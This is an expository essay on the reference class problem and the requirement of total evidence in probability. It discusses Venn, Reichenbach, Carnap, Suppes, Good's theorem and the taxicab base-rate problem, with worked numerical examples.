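# Total evidence and the preference for specific statistics over general ones

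## When statistics about the same individual disagree

People often judge what will happen to one person or thing from what happens in a group to which it belongs. An insurer prices a life policy from the death rate among people of the applicant's age, and a doctor tells a patient how often others with the same illness recover. But every individual belongs to many groups, and the rates in those groups differ. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, gives an example. Jones is between 50 and 60 years old, and the probability that someone of that age will live at least fifteen more years is r, so it seems that the probability for Jones is r. But Jones is also between 55 and 65, and the probability for people in that age range is a lower number, s, so the probability for Jones is s. Both arguments have true premises and the same form, and anyone who accepts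 both has two different probabilities for one event.

The usual reply is that each argument leaves out part of what we know. Together, the two facts about Jones's age put him between 55 and 60, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap required that a probability take account of all the evidence one has. Suppes doubts that this needs to be a separate rule. Either way, the reply doesn't give a probability that Jones will survive, because nobody has supplied the survival rate for people between 55 and 60.

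The logician John Venn had described the same difficulty a century earlier, using an imaginary man called John Smith. In one version, Smith is fifty, and eight in ten men of that age live another eleven years. But he is also English and consumptive (he has tuberculosis), and each of these facts puts him in another class with its own death rate. Nothing about Smith shows which of his attributes should count. Venn then imagined that nine in ten English people who go to live in Madeira come to harm there, while nine in ten consumptives benefit. He thought the figures alone could not settle whether a doctor should send Smith to Madeira. If he had to choose, he would go by the state of Smith's lungs rather than his birthplace, but he saw that this relies on medical knowledge that the two figures do not contain.

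The twentieth-century philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave this difficulty its current name, the reference class problem. He favoured using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. In *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, Hájek (2023) treats the problem as the counterpart of a problem about total evidence in Carnap's theory.

### Assigning a probability and accepting a conclusion

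A reference class is the class whose statistics one uses to draw a conclusion about one of its members, such as people between 50 and 60. The target class is the class of things with the property one wants to know about, in this case people who live at least fifteen more years. Direct inference sets the probability that an individual has the property equal to the frequency of the property in the reference class. The philosopher Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, writes it as a schema:

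From c ∈ R and freq(T|R) = r, infer PROB(c ∈ T) = r.

Here c is the individual, R the reference class and T the target class. The frequency freq(T|R) is the proportion of members of R that are also members of T, and PROB is the degree of belief that is rational for a particular person given their evidence. The schema therefore goes from a fact about a group, which anyone with the records can check by counting, to a degree of belief about a single member.

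The statistical syllogism has a similar starting point and a different kind of conclusion. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, describes it roughly like this: when As are very likely to be Bs, someone who knows that a thing is an A may conclude that it is a B, while standing ready to withdraw the conclusion. Objects usually fall when people let go of them, so these keys will fall. The reasoner ends up believing that the keys will fall, and no number appears in the belief. (Terminology varies. Suppes calls the arguments about Jones statistical syllogisms, although their conclusions are probabilities.)

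Accepting a conclusion is different from assigning it a probability close to 1. Suppose that a fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one will win. Direct inference gives each ticket a 999,999 in a million probability of losing, and these probabilities are consistent with one another. The statistical syllogism goes further, from the high probability that a ticket will lose to the belief that it will lose. Applied to every ticket, it produces a million beliefs which together imply that no ticket will win, when one knows that some ticket will. Pollock holds that the arguments defeat one another, so one should not conclude of any ticket that it will lose, though one may still hold that each is very unlikely to win.

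Conflicting statistics can leave someone with two different probabilities for the same event, as with Jones, or with two beliefs that contradict each other. A rule that resolves one kind of conflict may not resolve the other.

### A thousand patients

In an example with complete records, 600 of 1,000 patients with some illness recover. A blood test shows that 100 of the 1,000 carry a certain marker, and 90 of those 100 recover.

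| | Recover | Do not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the marker | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Do not carry it | 510 | 390 | 900 |
| All patients | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

A doctor opens the file of one of these patients. She knows every figure in the table and that this patient carries the marker, but not whether the patient recovered. The patient belongs to a class in which 60 per cent recover and also to one in which 90 per cent do. What should she believe about the patient's recovery?

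The figures themselves do not conflict, and the notion of conditional probability shows why. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the probability that A and B both hold, divided by the probability of B:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

If someone draws one of the thousand files at random, the probability that the patient has the marker is 0.1, and the probability that the patient has the marker and recovers is 0.09. The probability of recovery given the marker is therefore 0.09 / 0.1, or 0.9. For patients without the marker, it is 510/900, or about 0.567. Weighting these two rates by group size gives the overall rate, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.567 ≈ 0.6. So 0.6 is correct for a file drawn from the whole thousand, and 0.9 is correct for a file drawn from the hundred with the marker. A problem arises only when the doctor needs a single number for a patient she knows is in both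 classes.

### Why one more fact can spoil the inference

A valid deductive argument, by contrast, stays valid when premises are added. Its conclusion is true in every possible situation in which its premises are all true. A further premise can rule out some of those situations but can't add any, so the conclusion is true in all that remain. Logicians call this property monotony, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) identifies it as the property that logics of everyday reasoning must do without.

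If all 1,000 patients had recovered, knowing that someone was one of them would be enough to conclude that they recovered. Learning about the marker, or the patient's age, would make no difference, because everyone in any subgroup would also have recovered. But when only 60 per cent recovered, the rate can vary between subgroups. Learning of the marker lets the doctor rule out 900 of the people the patient might be, 510 of whom recovered, and the rate among the remaining 100 is 90 per cent. Some other fact might have lowered the rate to zero. It is still true that the patient is one of the thousand and that 600 of them recovered. As Pollock stresses, new information can force someone to withdraw the conclusion of a statistical argument even though all its premises remain true.

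Information that has this effect is a defeater, and Pollock distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false. For example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, then sees a black one in Australia. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case, without being a reason to think the conclusion false. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, and Simon, who is very reliable, then warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning makes Herbert's report weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may have been right by accident.

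Both kinds of defeater can arise from statistics. A doctor might reason that a patient will recover because most patients do. If only 10 of the 100 patients with the marker had recovered, the marker would be a rebutting defeater, because it would be a reason to believe that this patient will not recover. If 50 had recovered, it would be an undercutting defeater, because it would give no reason to expect either outcome but the doctor could no longer rely on the fact that most patients recover. With the actual figure of 90, she can still believe that the patient will recover, and on better grounds than before, but she has to change the probability she assigns to recovery.

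Much reasoning about individuals uses no figures. "Birds fly", for example, is a default, a general rule that holds unless something specific tells against it. It is probably not a vague statistic meaning that most birds fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out that "birds fly" could remain true even if a freak accident left every surviving bird unable to fly. But defaults conflict much as statistics do. Suppose Tweety is a penguin, and therefore a bird. The rule that birds fly then conflicts with the rule that penguins do not, and almost everyone concludes that Tweety does not fly. This judgement is an instance of the principle of specificity, which is that when two rules or statistics conflict, the one about the narrower class prevails.

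### Nested and overlapping classes

The principle can apply only where one class is nested, or wholly contained, in another, as penguins are in the class of birds and the patients with the marker are in the thousand. Venn regarded conflicts between nested classes as the mild form of the problem. He thought that the wider the class, the less its statistics suit the individual. As an extreme example, he supposed that ninety-nine in a hundred animals die within a year. Nobody would use that figure to insure John Smith's life, even though he is an animal.

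The classes of English people and consumptives, by contrast, overlap without either containing the other, and John Smith belongs to both. Venn called this the aggravated form. Suppose that 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives have lived in Madeira, that 50 of them were both, and that everyone there either benefited or came to harm. Of the English, 900 came to harm and 100 benefited, while of the consumptives, 900 benefited and 100 came to harm. Since each group had at least 100 people with each outcome, the 50 English consumptives could all have benefited or all have come to harm. The rate of benefit for people like John Smith could therefore be anything from zero to 100 per cent. Pollock states the general result in *Probable Probabilities*. Even if one knows the probability of P given Q and the probability of P given R, the probability calculus allows the probability of P given both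 to have any value between 0 and 1.

The case of Jones has the same structure. The age bands 50 to 60 and 55 to 65 overlap, but neither contains the other. The class from 55 to 60 is narrower than both, but there is no figure for it. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn (2019) addresses this situation, in which one has accurate frequencies for two classes but none for their intersection.

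### What is in dispute

Few people have tried to justify the answer 0.9 for the patient with the marker, because it seems so plainly right. Thorn makes this complaint about writers from Venn and Reichenbach onward, including himself in earlier work. The answer still needs a justification, because the doctor who says 0.6 has made no mistake about the facts. She can be accused of ignoring the marker, but a requirement to consider it does not obviously determine how far she should move from 0.6, or why she should stop at 0.9. It is therefore open to argument whether the duty to use all of one's evidence justifies the preference for narrower classes.

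The example also has unusually good data on the narrower class, with records for 100 patients who have the marker. If there were records for only three, and all three had recovered, following the narrower class would mean treating recovery as certain from three cases, while staying at 0.6 would mean ignoring those cases. Thorn, in *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, counts a lack of good data on the narrower class as one of two recognised exceptions to the preference. The other is for gerrymandered classes, such as one made up of this patient and ninety-nine others chosen because they did not recover. It is fairly clear that such a class should carry no weight, but much less clear how much weight a natural class should carry when there is little data on it.

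A preference for the narrower class doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that the patient with the marker is also over seventy, that 40 per cent of patients over seventy recover, and that there are no statistics on patients over seventy who carry the marker. The doctor might combine the two rates by some formula, choose between them on medical grounds, or decline to give a number, and each option has its defenders.

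The remaining dispute is whether the preference extends beyond statistics. People prefer "penguins do not fly" to "birds fly" as readily as they prefer a specific statistic of 0.9 to a general one of 0.6, although the claims about flight are not based on counts. A single principle may lie behind both preferences. But if the reason for preferring 0.9 depends on frequencies, or on what makes a probability accurate, it does not apply to defaults such as "birds fly", which could be true even if no living bird flew. The preference for specific defaults would then need a different defence.

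## The view that a probability must rest on all the evidence

The natural criticism of a doctor who gives the patient with the marker a 0.6 chance of recovery is that she has not used something she knows. Carnap turned this criticism into a general rule, the requirement of total evidence, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). To determine how strongly to believe a hypothesis, a person must work out how strongly everything they know at the time supports it. They may leave out irrelevant facts, which for Carnap are facts that would not change the result.

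Jacob Bernoulli illustrated the idea much earlier, in *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713). He imagined that three ships leave port and news arrives that one has sunk. Going by the number of ships alone, he would think each equally likely to be the lost one. But if he remembers that one was old and rotten, with poor sails and an inexperienced captain, he should suspect that ship more than the others. John Maynard Keynes (1921) called the rule that we should use all the evidence we have "Bernoulli's maxim", and paired it with Locke's maxim that we should also get all the information we can. Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) that Keynes doubted that even the two maxims together settled how the amount of evidence behind a probability should affect what we do.

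### A rule for applying inductive logic

Carnap did not count the requirement as part of inductive logic itself, and the reason lies in what he took this kind of probability to be. Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic*, describes the degree of confirmation, written c(h, e), as a logical relation between a hypothesis h and a body of evidence e. If e entails h, then h is true in every possible situation in which e is true, and c(h, e) is 1. If c(h, e) is 3/4, then h is true in three quarters of the situations in which e is true. A measure m fixes how much each situation counts, so that

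c(h, e) = m(e and h) / m(e).

Suppose that m gives equal weight to each of the thousand files the doctor might be holding. Then the fact that the patient is one of the thousand confirms recovery to degree 0.6, and the fact that the patient is one of the thousand and has the marker confirms it to degree 0.9. Both statements are true, and both stay true whatever the doctor learns, because neither is about the doctor. Which figure she should adopt depends on what she knows, and that is an empirical fact about her. Carnap therefore needed a further rule to connect the logic to a person, and he placed it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes, in the methodology of induction. (Carl Hempel later adapted the rule to statistical explanation, as the requirement of maximal specificity.)

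The standard way to meet the requirement is to condition on all of one's evidence. In Carnap's version, a person who learns e replaces m with a new measure that gives zero weight to every situation in which e is false and divides the weight of each remaining situation by m(e). Before the doctor opens the file, there are four possibilities. The patient has the marker and recovers (0.09), has it and does not recover (0.01), lacks it and recovers (0.51), or lacks it and does not recover (0.39). When she reads that the patient has the marker, she gives the last two zero weight and divides the first two by their sum, 0.1, to get 0.9 and 0.1. If she later learns something else, she repeats the procedure on the new weights, and the result is the same as if she had conditioned on both facts at once. So a person who conditions on each fact as it arrives has probabilities that rest on all their evidence,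 without ever having to list it.

The recipe needs a probability for the hypothesis given everything one knows, and people often have no such figure. Nobody supplied one for Jones, who is between 55 and 60. In *Defeasible Conditionalization*, Thorn proposes that people in this position may condition on part of their evidence, provided they withdraw the result if a more inclusive part supports a conflicting one. He also criticizes Carnap's test of relevance. Suppose a first sample gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9, a larger sample that includes the first gives it 0.1, and a still larger one that includes both gives it 0.9 again. Carnap's test counts everything after the first sample as irrelevant, because adding all of it leaves the probability unchanged, yet it plainly bears on the hypothesis. As Thorn admits, this matters little in practice, because someone who stops at the first sample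 still gets the right probability.

### Good's argument for using free evidence

In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer challenged the logical conception of probability by asking why 0.9 is a better guide than 0.6 if each is correct relative to some evidence. His example was a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse will win, given only that the champion jockey is riding, may differ from the probability given that fact and much else about the race. We would all rather base our bet on the second figure. But on the logical conception, both probability statements are true simply because of what they mean, and Ayer saw nothing in that conception that would favour one over the other.

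The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with an argument about decisions. The expected utility of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Good supposed that someone has to choose among several acts, and can first make an observation that costs nothing. He proved that choosing after the observation has an expected utility at least as high as choosing at once:

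Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ).

The Aⱼ are the acts, and the Eₖ are the possible results of the observation, exactly one of which will occur. EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) is the expected utility of an act after the person conditions on Eₖ. The right side is the expected utility of picking the act that looks best now. The left side is the expected utility of waiting for the result and then picking the act that looks best, with the sum averaging over the possible results.

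To prove this, let A be the act that looks best now. Its expected utility is the average of its expected utilities under the possible results, weighted by the probability of each result. Under any result, the act that looks best given that result is at least as good as A, because A is still available. So replacing A with the best act for each result never lowers the average, and it raises the average unless a single act is best whatever the result. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, summarizes the proof by noting that the maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maxima. The maximum of an average is the expected utility of choosing now, and the average of the maxima is the expected utility of choosing after learning the result.

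Suppose someone offers the doctor a bet on one of the thousand patients, whose file she is about to open. The bet costs 70 and pays 100 if the patient recovered. If she knows only that the patient is one of the thousand, the bet is worth 0.6 × 100 − 70, or −10, so she declines it and gets nothing. Now suppose she can first find out, for free, whether the patient has the marker. With probability 0.1 the patient has it, the bet is worth 0.9 × 100 − 70, or 20, and she accepts. With probability 0.9 the patient lacks it, the bet is worth about −13.3, and she declines. Finding out is therefore worth 0.1 × 20, or 2, on average. If the blood test cost more than 2, she would do better to decline the bet without it.

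Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and L. J. Savage had published one in 1954. Torsell points to another forerunner, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who asked in 1931 why we are more satisfied with a probability the more particulars it takes into account. One of her two arguments concerns a bettor's actual gains over a series of bets, assuming that the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies. The patient records meet that assumption. A doctor who took the bet on all thousand patients would pay 70,000 and collect 60,000. One who took it only on the hundred with the marker would pay 7,000 and collect 9,000, a profit of 2,000, or 2 for each of the thousand patients.

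Good's theorem is about whether to gather evidence, whereas Carnap's requirement concerns evidence one already has. Good answered that our present evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. If recalling that the patient has the marker takes practically no effort, the theorem applies to recalling it. This seems right as far as it goes, since a doctor who decides to disregard blood tests already in her files is adopting a policy that she expects to do worse. But the calculation assumed that her probability for recovery given the marker is 0.9, without explaining why a frequency in the narrower class should fix that probability. Thorn has argued that Carnap's rule alone does not yield the preference for narrower classes.

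The philosopher Paul Horwich objected that Good's proof covers practical decisions but not beliefs. Schurz (2025) replies in *The requirement of total evidence* that a prediction can be one of the acts, with its accuracy rather than money as the utility. In his example, it rains on 20 per cent of days in a sunny area, on 95 per cent of days after the barometer has fallen, and on 15 per cent of other days. (These figures imply that the barometer falls before one day in sixteen.) A forecaster who ignores the barometer does best by predicting dry weather every day, and is right 80 per cent of the time. One who predicts rain whenever the barometer has fallen, and dry weather otherwise, is right about 86 per cent of the time.

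### Exceptions to Good's theorem

The proof is valid, so anyone who thinks that free evidence can sometimes do harm has to reject one of its assumptions. One assumption is that the observation changes nothing except the person's beliefs. Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first read a plot summary that names the villain. The summary is free, but it spoils the novel, so the reader rightly prefers to choose without it.

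Other exceptions involve predictors. In one of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she expects you to take when you have no information about them. You then get a note, which you think is 90 per cent reliable, naming the box with the dollar. If you ignore the note, you can expect a dollar, and if you follow it, you can expect 90 cents. Schurz excludes most such cases by requiring that the choice be probabilistically independent of the circumstances that determine the payoff. He defends the restriction by arguing that there is no point in advising someone whose choice a past event has already fixed.

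The best-known exceptions concern people who dislike risk more than expected utility theory permits. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use a lottery with a hundred tickets, of which you hold one without knowing its number. You can choose between two prize schemes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe scheme | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
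| Risky scheme | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

If your utility is the number of dollars, the risky scheme has an expected utility of 1,090 and beats the safe one. But many people prefer the certain $1,000, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory on which they may be rational. Her theory starts with the value of an act's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. For a cautious person, that function might be the square. The risky scheme's worst outcome is $0, but it offers a 0.99 chance of at least $1,000 and a 0.1 chance of a further $1,000. Its value is 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000, or about 990, so the cautious person chooses the safe scheme.

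Suppose this person can learn for free whether their ticket is among the first eleven. If it is not, both schemes pay $1,000. If it is, the risky scheme offers ten chances in eleven of $2,000, which is worth about 1,653 on the same formula, and they will switch to it. So if they look first, they are in effect taking the risky scheme, which they value at 990, instead of the safe one they would otherwise choose, which they value at 1,000. They would therefore pay up to about $10 to avoid the free information.

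Some decision theorists take this result as a reason to reject theories like Buchak's, since refusing free information seems absurd. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, thinks they are too quick, because people who do maximise expected utility can have the same aversion. Good assumed that people are certain they will update by conditioning on what they learn, and few of us have grounds for this certainty. Suppose the doctor betting on the patient thinks there is a chance q that she will muddle the result, accepting the bet when the marker is absent and declining it when the marker is present. On average, she loses 12 if she muddles the result and gains 2 if she reads it correctly. Looking is therefore worth 2 − 14q, so she should refuse to look if q is more than one in seven.

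A subtler assumption is that the possible results exclude one another, so that whatever you observe, you know which result you got. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, question it with an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells you where the hand is to within one position. If it is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so you will think the number is 67 per cent likely to be even, though it is odd. Whenever the number is even, you will think it 67 per cent likely to be odd. Before you look, you would refuse to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on "even", or for the same bet on "odd". After you look, you will buy exactly one of the two, and it will lose. Some philosophers deny that anyone could be in this position, because they think that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and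 Salow reply that this is far from obvious, and that a principle which depends on it is not a platitude.

None of these exceptions justifies the doctor's answer of 0.6. Reading the file spoils nothing, no one has predicted her choice, and the two possible results, marker or no marker, exclude each other. If she is cautious in Buchak's way, she might prefer not to learn the result before a bet, but she has already learned it. Now that she knows the patient has the marker, neither the lottery nor the clock gives her a reason to go back to 0.6. The exceptions matter more to attempts to derive the requirement of total evidence from decision theory, because the derivation works only for people with particular attitudes to risk and a good deal of confidence in their own future reasoning.

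### Suppes's objection

Suppes thought no derivation was necessary, because there was no separate requirement to derive. His main argument is that the two syllogisms about Jones contain a mistake unrelated to neglected evidence. Let P be the probabilities a person holds before learning Jones's age. The first premise, that the probability of surviving fifteen years given an age between 50 and 60 is r, is about P. The conclusion, that Jones's probability of surviving is r, is about the new probabilities the person adopts on learning that Jones is between 50 and 60. It can't be about P, because P gives Jones some other probability of surviving. The other syllogism's conclusion is about the probabilities that result from learning that he is between 55 and 65. The two conclusions don't contradict each other, because different sets of probabilities can assign the same event different values.

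Suppes holds that whatever a person knows has probability 1 for them. It follows from the probability axioms that the two figures cannot differ for someone who knows both facts. If B is certain, then P(A) = P(A|B) × 1 + P(A|not B) × 0, so P(A) = P(A|B). If C is also certain, the same reasoning gives P(A) = P(A|C) and P(A) = P(A|B and C). For a doctor who is certain that the patient has the marker, the probability of recovery given that the patient is one of the thousand is therefore 0.9 rather than 0.6. The proportion of the thousand who recovered is still 60 per cent, but it is no longer her conditional probability for this patient. On this view, anyone with coherent probabilities has already taken account of everything they know.

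Suppes had two further reasons for suspicion. First, people constantly estimate probabilities without listing their evidence, as when they forecast the weather or, less consciously, climb stairs or catch a ball. Even statisticians sometimes use methods that discard part of the data because using it all would be unwieldy. Second, deductive logic has no requirement of total evidence. Since ordinary talk draws no sharp line between deductive and inductive reasoning, he thought it odd that inductive reasoning should need a wholly new principle.

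A follower of Carnap can accept the analysis of the syllogisms. Carnap's own measure that changes with the evidence plays the same role as Suppes's new set of probabilities and produces the same numbers. The disagreement is over the step at which Suppes gives probability 1 to whatever a person knows, which coherence doesn't require. A doctor who has read the blood test but keeps her probability for the marker at 0.1, and her probability for recovery at 0.6, violates no axiom of probability. She does violate the rule that her probabilities should reflect what she knows, which is the requirement of total evidence. Schurz replies similarly that a person who dislikes some piece of evidence can lower its probability until their beliefs fit together, and a theory that requires only coherence doesn't rule this out. He adds that real people do not have a complete and coherent set of probabilities.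 They recall a few relevant facts and estimate from those, so a rule that they recall all the relevant facts they know, such as a second weather forecast that contradicts the first, requires more than they already do.

The comparison with deduction is also easy to answer. Deduction is monotonic, so reasoning validly from only part of what one knows does no harm. Basing a probability on only part of the evidence can do harm, which is why probabilities need a rule about which evidence to use and deduction does not. Someone catching a ball can meet Carnap's requirement, because an estimate can take account of the evidence without anyone listing it. The cases where statisticians discard data are harder to explain away, but they look like instances of Good's proviso about cost, because the statisticians would use the extra data if processing it were free.

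Suppes ended with a problem that neither side had solved. A person receives far more information at each moment than they could condition on, and the probability axioms give no rule for choosing what to notice. A driver who studies the scenery for forty seconds has made a mistake of attention, before any question of conditioning arises. The requirement of total evidence doesn't cover that mistake, because it applies only once something has counted as evidence.

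### The taxicab problem

For the patient who has the marker, using all the evidence gives the same probability as using the most specific figure. The doctor replaces 0.6 with 0.9. But a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised in the 1970s shows that more specific information does not always replace more general information.

A cab hits someone at night and drives away. Of the cabs in the city, 85 per cent are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness says that the cab was blue. The court tests the witness in similar conditions and finds that he names each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. How probable is it that the cab was blue? Most people answer 80 per cent. But if every cab in the city was equally likely to be the one involved, and the witness is as reliable on the street as in the test, the answer follows from counting a hundred cabs:

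| | Witness would say "blue" | Witness would say "green" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cabs | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Green cabs | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| All cabs | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The witness would call 29 of the hundred cabs blue, and 12 of those 29 are blue. The probability is 12/29, or about 41 per cent. The same calculation in terms of conditional probability is

P(blue | says "blue") = (0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) ≈ 0.41.

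The testimony raises the probability from 15 per cent to 41 per cent. But the 15 per cent figure is still relevant evidence, and someone who answers 80 per cent has left it out.

The cab problem is compatible with preferring specific statistics, even though the proportion of blue cabs in the city is general, the testimony is about this very cab, and the right answer is not the witness's 80 per cent. That figure is the frequency with which he says "blue" among cabs that are blue, whereas the answer requires the frequency of blue cabs among those he calls blue. The two can be very different. Among the patients, 90 per cent of those with the marker recover, but only 90 of the 600 who recover, or 15 per cent, have the marker. Nobody would give 15 per cent as the chance that a patient with the marker recovers. In the cab problem, the cab belongs to the narrower class of cabs the witness would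 call blue, and 41 per cent of those are blue. The statement of the problem omits that figure, so it has to be calculated from the others.

Considering the witness's reports instead of the cabs does not justify the answer of 80 per cent. Over all hundred cabs, 80 of his reports are correct, but his reports of "green" are correct 68 times in 71 and his reports of "blue" only 12 times in 29. The court has heard a report of "blue", so the more specific figure is 41 per cent.

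### The experiments and the dispute over the right answer

Tversky and Kahneman gave versions of the problem to a large number of people, and the median and most common answers were both typically 80 per cent, the same as the witness's reliability. They then changed one sentence to say that the two companies have about the same number of cabs, but 85 per cent of accidents involving cabs involve green ones. The arithmetic and the answer of 41 per cent are unchanged. This time the answers varied widely, and the median was 60 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that a high accident rate suggests a cause, such as reckless drivers at the green company, whereas a large fleet seems to have no bearing on what any one cab did.

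The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1980), offered a more general explanation. (A base rate is the frequency of a property in the whole population, here the 15 per cent.) She gave one version of the cab problem to 52 people. The median answer was again 80 per cent, about a third gave exactly that number, and only about a tenth came near 41. In a variant, the witness could not see the colour but heard an intercom in the cab, and the problem stated that 80 per cent of the rarer company's cabs and 20 per cent of the other company's have intercoms. The calculation is the same, but the answers no longer clustered at 80 per cent, and the median was much closer to 41. Bar-Hillel concluded that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant kind override the rest. Information seems more relevant when it concerns a smaller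 class or has a causal link to the particular case. The facts about intercoms and fleets both describe classes of cabs, so people treat them as equally relevant and combine them. If she is right, people make the common mistake because they prefer specific information even when the specific figure answers a different question.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied that ignoring the base rate in the cab problem was a mistake. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), he argued that a court wants to know about the cab in this accident, not about a long run of accidents. The witness's reliability comes from causes that operate each time he looks at a cab, such as the physiology of his eyes. The make-up of the city's fleets does not affect his eyesight, so Cohen held that it cannot alter the probability that he is right on a given occasion. He also gave a medical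 example. A patient's symptoms show that they have disease A or disease B, and A is nineteen times as common. A test that is correct for 80 per cent of patients with either disease indicates B. The standard calculation gives A a probability of 19/23, or about 83 per cent, which favours treatment for A. Cohen thought a hospital administrator might reason this way to cure the most patients, but that a patient concerned with their own survival should trust the test and take the treatment for B.

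The case seems to count against Cohen. Among 2,000 patients with these symptoms, 1,900 have A and 100 have B, and the test indicates B for 380 of those with A and 80 of those with B. You are one of these 460 people and know nothing that distinguishes you from the others. If all of them follow Cohen's advice, 80 get the right treatment, and if none of them do, 380 get it. It is hard to see how advice that would give 380 of these 460 people the wrong treatment could be good advice for each of them. Cohen is right that the base rate causes nothing in the individual case, but a fact can be evidence about something without causing it, and the requirement of total evidence includes such facts.

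Other criticisms give stronger reasons to doubt that 41 per cent is the only reasonable answer. The proportions of blue and green cabs in the city are a good guide to which cab was in the accident only if both kinds were equally likely to be on that street and to hit someone, and the original problem does not state this. The witness's reliability on the street may also differ from his reliability in the test. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum pointed out in 1983 that a witness who knows that blue cabs are rare may be more reluctant to say "blue" on the street than in a test with equal numbers of each. If he said "blue" for half the blue cabs and only 4 per cent of the green ones, then out of a hundred cabs he would call about 7.5 blue cabs and 3.4 green ones "blue", and the probability that his report is correct would be 69 per cent. So someone who answers more than 41 per cent may have made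 assumptions that the experimenters did not intend. These criticisms don't justify simply repeating the witness's 80 per cent or ignoring the base rate, which appears in every version of the calculation.

Most earlier experiments on base-rate neglect used rare conditions and accurate tests, where ignoring the base rate leads to an especially large error. In *On the Generality and Cognitive Basis of Base-Rate Neglect* (2022), Elina Stengård, Peter Juslin, Ulrike Hahn and Ronald van den Berg tested people on a much wider range of base rates and test reliabilities, and analysed each participant separately. The neglect appeared across the whole range, but not in everyone. Most participants either ignored the base rate almost entirely or took almost full account of it.

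## The view that the narrowest class with reliable statistics should be used

Carnap required people to take account of everything they know, but that does not settle which of several mortality tables an insurer should use. In the 1860s, Venn had proposed using the most specific statistics available, as long as there are enough of them. He saw no reason in principle to stop narrowing the class, since many facts about John Smith, such as which part of England he comes from and where he lives now, have some bearing on how long he will live. In practice, though, each added attribute leaves fewer people in the class, and averages over a few people are unstable. Venn therefore advised dropping attributes one after another until the gain in numbers no longer made up for the loss in similarity. Insurers of his day already did something like this. They charged consumptives more and sorted trades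 into ordinary, hazardous and extra-hazardous, but they did not set a separate rate for every trade.

Reichenbach held that we should consider "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Fetzer, 1977, *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*). If a man is 21 and has tuberculosis, we should use the death rate among 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. We may ignore facts that make no difference, such as his initials. For Reichenbach, a further property C is irrelevant to an outcome A within a class K when P(A|K and C) = P(A|K).

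Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, splits the rule into two principles. The first is the schema for direct inference, read as giving a reason that other information can defeat. Under the second, someone who has set PROB(c ∈ T) at r because freq(T|R) = r must withdraw that inference on finding good reason to believe that c also belongs to a narrower class R′ within R, and that freq(T|R′) is not r. The doctor therefore gives up 0.6 because the rate among patients with the marker is not 60 per cent, and then infers 0.9 from the rate in that narrower class. If she knew only that the rate among those patients was not 60 per cent, she would still have to give up 0.6, but she could not make the second inference.

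Hájek objects that neither "reliable" nor "narrowest" is clear enough to pick out one class, and the narrowest class of all contains only the individual, so the frequency in it is 0 or 1.

### Frequencies and the single case

Reichenbach needed a rule of this kind because he defined probability as the limit that a relative frequency approaches in an infinite sequence of events, so a single event has no probability of its own. In *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his book *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he defends this view with an argument about testing. Someone about to throw a die gives a probability of 5/6 to getting more than 1. A 1 would not refute them, because 5/6 allows for it, and a 4 would not show that the right figure was 5/6 rather than 3/4, or even 1/6. Only a long series of throws can test the figure. Reichenbach held that a statement has meaning only if observation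 can test it, so he concluded that the figure must be about the series.

Reichenbach anticipated the complaint that when a doctor tells us a friend will probably die of tuberculosis, we want to know about our friend, and the death rate among similar patients seems to matter only to statisticians. He answered that we ask for probabilities because we have to act. We take a number that describes a class and assign it to one of its members. He called the assigned number a weight, to distinguish it from a real probability. The prediction we act on is a posit, a statement we treat as true without knowing whether it is. Acting on the posit with the greatest weight makes sense because people who always do so will be right more often in the long run.

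In Schurz's weather example, a forecaster who treats days after a fall in the barometer as a separate class is right more often than one who does not. As in Good's proof, dividing a class can never lower the forecaster's score. This gives someone who thinks that probabilities are frequencies a reason to prefer narrower classes.

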